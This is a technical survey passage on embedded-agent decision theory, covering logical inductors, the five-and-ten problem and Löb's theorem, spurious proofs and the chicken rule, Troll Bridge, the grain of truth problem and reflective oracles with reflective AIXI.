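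Other theorems concern calibration. If a logical inductor keeps assigning sentences a probability of about 80%, then about 80% of them are true, provided that the proportion of true sentences settles to a limit. It may not settle if the sentences are correlated. Suppose one remote digit of pi decides whether the first sentence is true, another decides the next 10 sentences, another the next 100, and so on. If the digits are unpredictable, 50% may be the right probability for each sentence. But after a billion true sentences in a row, a reasoner that had assigned 50% every time would look badly calibrated.

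Sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute have a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell toward 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on, spending at most 1 dollar in total. The sentence would still be true in some possible world, where the trader's wealth would grow without limit.

More precisely, the limiting price is at least $C\cdot2^{-\kappa}$, where $C$ is a constant and $\kappa$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that writes the sentence. AIXI has the same kind of preference for short programs. If some sentences stand for observations, the limiting prices can also predict those observations about as well as Solomonoff's prior does. Unlike that prior, they give positive probability to all the axioms of arithmetic being true together.

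### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Arithmetic can describe programs, including the market, so a logical inductor has prices for sentences about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns its current prices in the following sense. For any list of sentences that a program can write down efficiently, if the price of the $n$-th sentence on day $n$ is clearly between two bounds, the price of the claim that it is between them approaches 1 dollar. If it is clearly outside them, the price of that claim approaches 0.

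The market can also price the paradoxical sentence "my price today is below 80 cents". It gets a new version of the sentence each day, and the prices converge to 80 cents. If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell it. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below.

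A logical inductor also expects its future probabilities to equal its current ones on average. If it expected a probability to rise, it would already have raised it. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that this is not enough for a reasoner to trust its future beliefs. Suppose a reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50%, and is certain that tomorrow it will believe the sentence if it is false and disbelieve it if it is true. The probability it expects to assign tomorrow is still 50% on average, but it has good grounds to distrust tomorrow's belief.

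A stronger theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi\mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\ \gtrsim\ p$$

so if a logical inductor learns that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it gives the sentence at least about 95% now. The exact theorem blurs the future price slightly, because of paradoxical sentences. If a sentence states that its own later price will be below 50 cents, then learning that the price will be 51 cents shows that the sentence is false.

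By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't generally prove that whatever it proves is true, so even this approximate trust is an achievement. But it covers only the market's own future prices, not those of a successor with a different design.

### What logical induction leaves out

All these guarantees concern the long run. If you set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, it would still count as a logical inductor. This is a serious limitation for an agent that has to act on day 23.

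No program can compute, in general, how long we would have to wait either. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below 1 dollar, such as 99 cents, and compute a deadline after which the sentence's price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price at or below some threshold after that threshold's deadline. One search would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem eventually stays below some threshold. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can compute these deadlines.

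The algorithm is also extremely inefficient. It considers more traders each day and searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is not meant for practical use. They suggest a small collection of fast traders might work well in a limited domain, but they didn't test this.

Some of the slowness is unavoidable. If an efficient program could calculate a logical inductor's prices, a trader could do so too. It could then determine whether each day's paradoxical sentence was true and exploit the market by betting accordingly. A logical inductor must therefore take longer to run than any of the traders it is designed to withstand. Soares's time-limited predictor had a similar problem, but a logical inductor can still have reasonable beliefs about itself.

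A logical inductor may also never become certain of a general claim, such as that a program never stops, however long it has seen the program continue. If the axioms can't prove the claim, its price stays below 1 dollar. You might want a reasoner to become certain after seeing the program continue for long enough, and Gaifman proposed a condition of this kind, but no computable method can meet it and also have beliefs that are coherent in the limit. A logical inductor does learn not to expect the program to stop within any particular computable time.

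Logical induction helps only a little with the problem of old evidence. Over time, it finds new patterns in data it already has and improves its beliefs accordingly. But it finds them by going through every efficient trader, which doesn't explain how Einstein came up with general relativity.

Logical induction also doesn't explain how to make decisions, including decisions about what to think about. For example, you can't direct a logical inductor to work on Goldbach's conjecture. So we still lack the theory Savage asked for, one that includes the time and effort that thinking takes.

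*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a related approach, the boundedly rational inductive agent, which makes decisions rather than only setting prices. The agent gives each decision to the trader that bids the most for it. Both approaches are precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can reliably do better than the market. The new agent's guarantees also concern the long run.

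A logical inductor might also help predict other agents. Suppose a program cooperates only if it can prove, within a time limit, that its opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that a logical inductor could instead give a probability that the opponent will cooperate, and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

It is unclear what logical inductors would believe about impossible situations. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve that was not modular. Mathematicians have since proved the theorem, so assuming it is false leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. Before the proof appears, a logical inductor can give some probability to the theorem being false, and its beliefs about what would follow may well be reasonable, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem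 guaranteeing that they are. An agent that can predict its own choice faces the same difficulty when it considers what would happen if it chose something else.

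## The five-and-ten problem

AIXI compares actions by feeding each one into every program that fits its experience. With one cycle left, it in effect computes

$$\arg\max_a f(a)$$

where $f(a)$ is the expected reward after action $a$. The programs will run on any action, including those that AIXI goes on to reject.

An agent inside its world has no such function. The world is one program with no input, and the agent's code is part of it. When the program runs, the agent takes only the action that its code produces. But to choose well, it has to consider what would happen if it took a different one. Demski and Garrabrant call these hypotheticals action counterfactuals, and illustrate them with the five-and-ten problem, a choice that ought to be easy. An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets.

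### Two short programs

In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent knows its own code and the code of the universe. $A()$ is the agent's output and $U()$ is the universe's:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
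    otherwise, return 10
```

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10, and a standard construction lets each program refer to the other's code. The agent takes the 10 unless it can prove that taking the 5 yields more. If it searches long enough for a proof, it always takes the 5, even though taking the 5 doesn't yield more.

The problem starts with how formal logic treats "if". The statement "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If the agent takes the 5, then "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if the agent takes the 10, it gets a million dollars".

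A proof that the 10 is worthless would therefore make the agent take the 5, and taking the 5 would make the proof's conclusion true. To show that such a proof exists, we need a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, because this circularity alone isn't enough.

### Löb's theorem

Take a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ mean that the system can prove $P$. If everything it proves is true, then $\Box P\to P$ holds for every sentence $P$. You might expect the system to be able to prove these implications too. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only when it can also prove $P$ itself:

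$$\text{if}\ \vdash \Box P\to P,\ \text{then}\ \vdash P$$

where $\vdash$ means "the system proves". The system can also prove this fact about itself, which in symbols is $\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$.

An article in Inference traces the theorem to another logician, Leon Henkin, who asked whether a sentence meaning "this sentence is provable" is provable. If $H$ is that sentence, $\Box H\to H$ holds by construction, so $H$ is provable by Löb's theorem.

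The proof uses a sentence $L$ constructed to mean "if $L$ is provable, then $P$". Suppose $L$ is provable. Then the system can prove "if $L$ is provable, then $P$", and it can also prove that $L$ is provable, so it can prove $P$. We assumed that $\Box P\to P$, so $P$ is true. We have shown that if $L$ is provable, then $P$, which is what $L$ means. So $L$ is provable, and therefore $P$ is too.

This argument relies on three conditions listed in *The Unprovability of Consistency*. First, if the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Second, the system proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is the conclusion. Third, it proves that if a sentence is provable, its provability is also provable.

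### Why the agent takes the 5 dollars

Let $P$ be the sentence "if $A()=5$ then $U()=5$, and if $A()=10$ then $U()=0$".

1. Suppose $P$ is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof. In $P$, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of $P$ is true because its "if" part is false.
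5. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. Anyone can prove this by reading the two programs, and so can the agent's formal system.
6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

No step contains an error, and $P$ is true. Thinking longer would not help the agent, since it has already found a valid proof. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, because the agent takes the 5 on the grounds that the 10 is worthless, and the 10 counts as worthless only because the agent takes the 5.

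Line 2 needs some care because a proof may exist but be too long for the agent to find, and the usual form of Löb's theorem sets no limit on proof length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed, so Löbian arguments do not depend on unlimited computing power.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that the agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the 10 by default and finding a proof can only make it switch to the 5. A fairer agent would look for any proof that gives a payoff for each action, starting with the shortest, and act on the first one it found. It would take the 10, because the proof that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10 is very short.

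But a small change to the universe can lengthen the honest proof. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts as cousin_it, gave the first worked example of a spurious proof in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). In this example, the universe does a long calculation before it pays out 10. The honest proof has to follow this calculation, but the spurious one can ignore it and so may be shorter. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

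In the main example, a separate program searches for proofs and gives one to the agent, which acts on it if it is valid. The searcher accepts only proofs that favour the worse action. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent takes 5 instead of 10. Vladimir Nesov, who had asked for the example, commented that such a searcher "can argue you into doing anything at all". Checking that a proof is valid therefore doesn't ensure that acting on it is safe.

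cousin_it credited Benja Fallenstein with being the first to see that spurious proofs were a problem. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, showed that some agents escape it. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action will earn at least 7 dollars. If it took the 5 on the strength of such a proof, the "if" part of the proof's conclusion would be true, so it would really have to receive at least 7. A sound formal system therefore can't mislead it in this way. The agent never has to consider an action that it doesn't take.

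The drawback is that someone has to choose the threshold. With a threshold of 4 dollars the agent might take either bill, and with 12 it could justify neither. Fallenstein also considered an agent that takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another is better, which is more realistic than looking for the best action. That agent has to compare two actions, so it is vulnerable again. The agent in the two programs is of this type, and its fallback is to take the 10.

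### Dividing zero by zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a simpler problem. The usual way to evaluate an action is to condition on taking it. If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, the probability of getting 10 dollars given that it takes the 10 is

$$\Pr(U=10\mid A=10)=\frac{\Pr(U=10\text{ and }A=10)}{\Pr(A=10)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined. Any answer would be consistent with the agent's other beliefs, including one that makes the 10 worthless.

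A logically omniscient Bayesian that knows its own code can't avoid this problem, since it must assign probability 1 to the action the code produces. But the problem remains without logical omniscience. An agent with limited time may still work out what it will do, and the agent that took the 5 knew only what it had proved.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses the same gap in a proposed AI system that makes predictions but doesn't act. The paper suggests asking the system what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world, for instance because someone deleted the answer immediately. If this imagined situation contradicts the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. As a precaution, the paper suggests having a second copy of the system judge whether showing people the answer might do harm, which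 could catch a dangerous answer but wouldn't determine the right one.

### Faulty hardware and random exploration

People often reply that no real agent is certain of its actions, because even if it knows its code perfectly, a cosmic ray could damage its circuits. This keeps the denominator from being zero, but the result can still be unreasonable.

Suppose an agent is about to take the 5, with a one-in-a-billion chance that a cosmic ray will make it take the 10. An agent that badly damaged would lose the money 60% of the time. The expected payoff of taking the 10 is then

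$$\frac{10^{-9}\times 0.4\times 10}{10^{-9}}=4$$

so the agent prefers the 5. The one in a billion cancels out, so it makes no difference how rare the fault is. The agent is right about what happens when it takes the 10 by accident, but it never finds out what would happen if it took it on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who always takes the left path because only a madman with their habits would go right. If that is the whole reason for going left, something has gone wrong.

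Uncertainty does not always block spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can follow the same reasoning on the assumption that it does.

An agent could instead learn from experience by occasionally taking a random action. If it explores in 1% of rounds and picks either bill with equal probability, it will take the 10 about 50 times in 10,000 rounds and see that doing so yields 10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it could then treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to make the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which action it will take.

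Exploration works well for the two bills, but it teaches the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for work as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might not foresee a random theft, or might forgive it as a one-off, but would not hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

Suppose a shift pays 100 dollars and the guard could steal something worth 300. Whenever it steals at random, it ends the shift with 400 dollars, so it learns that stealing is worth more than honesty. Once it adopts stealing as its normal behaviour, interviewers see this in its code and it earns nothing. Its data were accurate about occasional random thefts, but it needed to know what it would earn if stealing were its normal behaviour.

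### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov and Slepnev had already published a repair for agents that search for proofs, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance.) Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately, which they called playing chicken with the universe.

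If the agent could prove that it won't take the 10, it would take it, and the formal system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, no such proof exists. Now suppose the agent could prove that taking the 10 pays 0. It can also prove from the universe's code that taking the 10 pays 10. Together, the two results would prove that it doesn't take the 10, which we have ruled out. The agent can therefore prove only the true payoff, and it takes the 10.

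The agent needs a halting oracle for this, because it has to know that no proof exists of any length.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asked whether a less peculiar rule would work. The agents here also have a halting oracle. For each action, an agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

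Suppose the agent checks a payoff of 5 first for taking the 5, and a payoff of 0 first for taking the 10. If it could prove that it won't take the 10, it could prove any payoff for taking the 10, so it would store 0 and take the 5. A proof that it won't take the 10 would therefore make it not take the 10, and by Löb's theorem that proof exists. This argument works because the agent knows its own search order, which Benson-Tilsen describes as a dangerous kind of self-knowledge.

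If the agent checks 10 first for both actions, the loop breaks. If it proved that it won't take the 10, it would store 10 as the payoff for that action and then take it. Benson-Tilsen proves that checking the highest possible payoff first is the only order that guarantees the best choice for agents of this kind. This order amounts to playing chicken, because any action the agent could prove it won't take would look like the best one.

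The result is strong but applies to a narrow class of agents, and Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with the rule. The rule seems to make the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep it if it could rewrite its code. The obvious probabilistic version, in which the agent takes any action it assigns probability 0, may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal. He took the result as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty.

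### The troll and the bridge

Another idea was that genuine counterfactuals have shorter proofs than spurious ones. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a universe in which action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove in arithmetic that doing so yields 10.

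Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then arithmetic proves both that action 1 pays 10 and that the agent takes it. So arithmetic proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if the agent takes action 1, arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. This is a short proof that action 1 pays nothing, though arithmetic is consistent and we would expect the action to pay 10.

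*Troll Bridge*, a 2019 post on results by Sam Eisenstat, turns this into a story in which even the chicken rule fails. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". The agent is certain of everything it can prove. Under the chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll counts the chicken rule as a dumb reason to cross.

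Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. If it still crosses, it can only be because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10, so the agent stays.

The agent refuses to cross because it is certain that crossing would set off the explosion, not because it is weighing a small risk against a large gain. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001. Yet if it crossed because it expected to gain, the troll would not blow up the bridge.

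Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, since nearly the same proof works. The argument doesn't need logical omniscience either. The agent only has to respect the proofs it finds, and eventually find this one. *Troll Bridge* states, omitting the proof, that an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then discover the Löbian argument and never cross again except to explore.

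One commenter thought the agent was sensible not to cross. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means it has proved its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. The reply compared this to chess, where you can't tell whether a move is insane until you have worked out what it leads to. You shouldn't begin by assuming that you would be insane to play it, or you might avoid a good move only because you always avoid it.

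The chess comparison is a persuasive account of how counterfactuals should work, but it doesn't give a rule that gets the agent across the bridge. Agents that search for proofs seem to need the chicken rule to avoid taking the 5, but that rule stops them from crossing. *Troll Bridge* allows that the problem may be too hard. An agent that learns by trial and error, without any logical reasoning, can cross if it starts out confident enough that crossing is a good idea.

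### Are counterfactuals only the modeller's device?

The five-and-ten problem is trivial from outside the universe. We can run the universe with an agent that takes the 5, then with one that takes the 10, and see which gets more money. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could do this too, by working out how much money some other program would get in its place. This gives the right answer here because the universe's code refers to the agent by name.

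In the real world, no given boundary separates the agent from everything else. The world may also contain copies of the agent, which it has to recognise by reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant argue that once we can plug in different agents, we have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". A sceptic could conclude that no counterfactuals are correct, and that they are just a convenient device modellers apply to problems they have set up themselves.

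Demski and Garrabrant accept that this may be so, but they think a mystery remains, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions and we can't yet say what it is. A person who is sure they will take the 10 might give an absurd answer when asked what would happen if they took the 5, such as "I'd have to be blind". This does no harm, because they still conclude that the 5 is worse. The formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the 10, and loses 5 dollars as a result. People rarely seem to end up in that position. So there is something to explain, although the explanation might be a set of useful habits rather than a theory of correct counterfactuals.

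The problem interests them because it remains even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to choose the larger of two sums. They also say they aren't worried that future machines will fail to pick up the larger bill.

### Proposals since 2019

LessWrong's page on *spurious counterfactuals* lists a 2020 proposal to model these decisions in linear logic, which restricts how often a proof can use an assumption. It also lists a "possible resolution" by Joshua Hickman from December 2021. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) considers agents whose logical reasoning is somewhat loose. This looseness can block the Troll Bridge proof, but only by luck.

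Many models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use standard logics of knowledge or belief. These logics meet the conditions for Löb's theorem, and they become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two replacement logics that avoid this. An agent that searches for proofs in ordinary arithmetic can't avoid Löb's theorem this way, because the three conditions hold for arithmetic. Even an agent that never finds a spurious proof still needs a way to work out what would happen if it took the other bill.

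Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. It evaluates an action by conditioning on having taken it, and it never divides by zero because it gives every possible history nonzero probability.

Joint AIXI can still learn badly. In the simplest example, each action is a 0 or a 1, and the reward is the same number. For at least one sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole record of rewards shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same record stays above a fixed positive number. The difference arises because joint AIXI gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted each action it takes.

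An adversary chooses the actions in this proof, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if the agent rescales its probabilities so that they always add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic world, whatever actions it takes. They don't know whether this extends to worlds with randomness, or whether the original joint AIXI behaves well when it chooses its own actions.

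## Agents that predict each other and themselves

If two AIXI agents share a world, each is part of the other's environment, so each needs a hypothesis that describes how the other chooses its actions. Neither has one, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. An agent that tries to predict its own actions has the same problem.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually follow. If each player also chooses the best strategy given its beliefs, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

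The condition is hard to meet because what a player does depends on what it believes. Suppose Anna considers a set of strategies that Ben might follow and works out her best reply. Her reply may not be among the strategies Ben considers. If Ben adds it to his set, his beliefs change, and his own best reply may change too. Anna may then have to add that reply to her set. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, enlarging the sets like this is circular. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies of players who consider everything in it.

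*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of this kind for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players cooperate or defect in each round. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Every strategy in the set cooperates until some round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If you expect your opponent to start defecting in round 10, your best reply is to start in round 9, which is another strategy in the set. Whatever probabilities you give to the strategies, your best reply is always one of them.

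This no longer holds once the set includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After a round in which both players defected, a player who might be facing tit for tat may want to cooperate once to see whether the opponent cooperates again, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

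### Why simulating your opponent never ends

Even unlimited computing power does not let two agents predict each other by running each other's code. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are programs with unlimited computing power and a copy of each other's code. The first player could run the second player's program to predict its choice. But that program begins by running the first player's, which begins by running the second's again, so neither ever returns an answer.

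Even if the simulation could finish, no answer would be consistent. If the first player is going to show heads, the second will foresee this and show tails. The first will foresee that and show tails too, so the second will show heads, and the first will return to heads. A halting oracle doesn't help either. It can predict ordinary programs, but an opponent that also has a halting oracle is not an ordinary program.

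Game theorists avoid the problem by letting players randomise. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time. But game theory takes a list of players as given and treats them as special objects, whereas in the physical world a player is an object like a rock. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to derive the same equilibrium from agents that regard one another as ordinary parts of the environment.

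### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question consists of a program $M$, which outputs 0 or 1 and may toss coins, and a threshold $p$. It asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle $O$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr(M=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=1,\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=0$$

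where 1 means yes and 0 means no. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, or pick one at random with any odds.

This exception prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, it is wrong, because the program always outputs 0. If it always answers no, it is also wrong, because the program always outputs 1. If it answers yes 70% of the time, the program outputs 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no.

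The only solution is for the oracle to answer yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability 0.5, which is the only case in which the oracle may randomise. If the threshold were 0.4 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 60% of the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once. Like the proof that logical inductors exist, theirs relies on a fixed-point theorem. They apply it to a procedure that takes any guess about how often the oracle answers yes to each question and how often each program outputs 1, then corrects every entry to agree with the others. The right answer jumps from no to yes as a program's probability of outputting 1 passes the threshold, but the rules allow any mixture of the two at the threshold itself, which fills the gap between no and yes. The theorem then guarantees that some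 guess needs no correction.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The answer is the number of the better action. If action 0 pays 20 dollars and action 1 pays 15, for example, the utilities might be 1 and 0.75. Then $E$ outputs 1 with a probability of 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the 20 dollars. $E$ may refer to a world full of similar agents, but each of them only asks the oracle one question, so none of them gets caught in a loop.

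In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, and suppose the second player shows heads with probability $h$. The first player's chance of winning is $h$ with heads and $1-h$ with tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability $(h-(1-h)+1)/2=h$. If $h$ were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails, making $h$ zero. If $h$ were below 1/2, the first player would always show tails, so the second would always show heads, making $h$ one. So $h$ must be 1/2, and by similar reasoning the first player also shows heads with probability 1/2. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from coin tosses by the players.

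In any game, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium against each other, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

The construction doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that each agent already has a program that returns the consequences of any action, including those it won't take, but the agent in the five-and-ten problem has no such program.

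### Reflective AIXI

Also in 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor defined "reflective AIXI", a version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program can compute with the oracle's help. The next year, Leike and colleagues proved that this class of environments solves the grain of truth problem.

The oracle must also handle programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.8, but it can give either answer in between. Another program can close in on the point where the answers change, say 0.6, by repeatedly halving the range of thresholds. It can then use 0.6 as the probability of a 1 and 0.4 as the probability of a 0. This divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs,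 so reflective AIXI has no missing probability that could represent its death. It also means that a program with the oracle can compute the mixture of all the hypotheses.

Ties between actions had been another obstacle, but reflective AIXI doesn't need to detect them, because the oracle returns an answer even when two actions tie, and either action is as good as the other. A program with the oracle can therefore follow the best policy for any environment in the class, or the best policy for an agent that is unsure which of those environments it is in. This means that a world containing other reflective AIXIs is one of reflective AIXI's own hypotheses.

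Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is computable in the limit. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and gradually fills in a table of answers. At stage $k$, the table gives the probability of a yes for each of the first $k$ questions, as a multiple of $2^{-k}$. To check the table, the algorithm runs each program for $k$ steps, using the table to answer any oracle calls, and rejects the table if some program's behaviour already contradicts an answer. When no extension of a table passes this check, the algorithm goes back and changes earlier entries.

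Each stage has only a finite number of possible tables, and because a reflective oracle exists, at least one series of tables can be continued forever. The entries therefore stop changing eventually, although nothing indicates when this has happened. The method is far too slow to be practical, since stage 10 alone has more than $10^{30}$ possible tables. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better computability result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI. They consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

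### Learning to play

An agent can have the right hypothesis and still play badly. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules, or even that there is another player. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three but could win them all by always showing heads, and the second could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads.

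Neither agent changes its routine, because each started out almost certain that any departure from it would bring a reward of 0 forever. The second agent wins 1/3 of the time with its routine. If it gives this punishment a probability above 2/3, it expects to win less than 1/3 of the time if it departs, even if it thinks it would otherwise win every round. As long as it keeps to its routine, the hypothesis that includes the punishment predicts everything correctly, so the agent gets no evidence against it.

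Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent that uses it picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If the second agent gives the punishment a probability of 90%, about one pick in ten leads it to try something else. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, in any game that a program can describe, they approach a Nash equilibrium. For any margin above zero, the probability that an agent is playing within that margin of its best reply tends to 1.

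This standard compares an agent's prospects with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent whose mistakes have permanently ruined its prospects still counts as playing well.

In Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, the players know the rules of the game and only have to learn about each other. The 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein did not fully state or prove a solution for this case, according to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which Leike and Taylor also co-wrote. The new paper proves that reflective players who choose their best strategy, without forced experiments, eventually play much like players in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper had supposed that players must know the others are Bayesian, but the new result does not require this.

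The result shows how Bayesian players can reach equilibrium, which they otherwise have no obvious reason to play. In rock, paper, scissors, a Bayesian whose opponent has usually chosen rock will choose paper rather than pick at random, which is the equilibrium strategy in classical game theory. Wyeth and colleagues find that matching pennies players who care mostly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time.

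Several earlier theorems seemed to rule out this kind of success. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, no set of strategies can have four attractive properties at once. One is that every random strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, which only picks actions that the random one was reasonably likely to pick. The reflective strategies lack this property. For example, one of them queries the oracle in round $t$ about what the $t$-th program on a list would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is somewhere on the list, so each one eventually picks an action that this strategy would never pick.

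Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. A rational player in matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. A player who wants to match its opponent and thinks there is a 50.01% chance of heads will show heads every time. Foster and Young added a small random amount to each payoff, so that exact ties almost never happened. Players who acted rationally on their predictions then could not learn to predict each other.

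Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory covers only a countable set of games, which excludes most payoffs of this kind. They add that the oracle can make ties exact, because it determines how to divide the missing probability of programs that never finish, which affects the players' beliefs. This answers the objection, but it also means that much of the coordination comes from the oracle, when we might have hoped to explain it by the players' reasoning.

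### Which oracle?

Many oracles satisfy the definition, and the same agents can behave differently with each of them. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. There are three Nash equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random with equal odds and crash half the time. For each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one oracle to another.

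The theorems depend on all the agents using the same oracle. If the drivers consulted different oracles, one might confidently keep left while the other confidently kept right. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of the same culture or for parts of a single mind.

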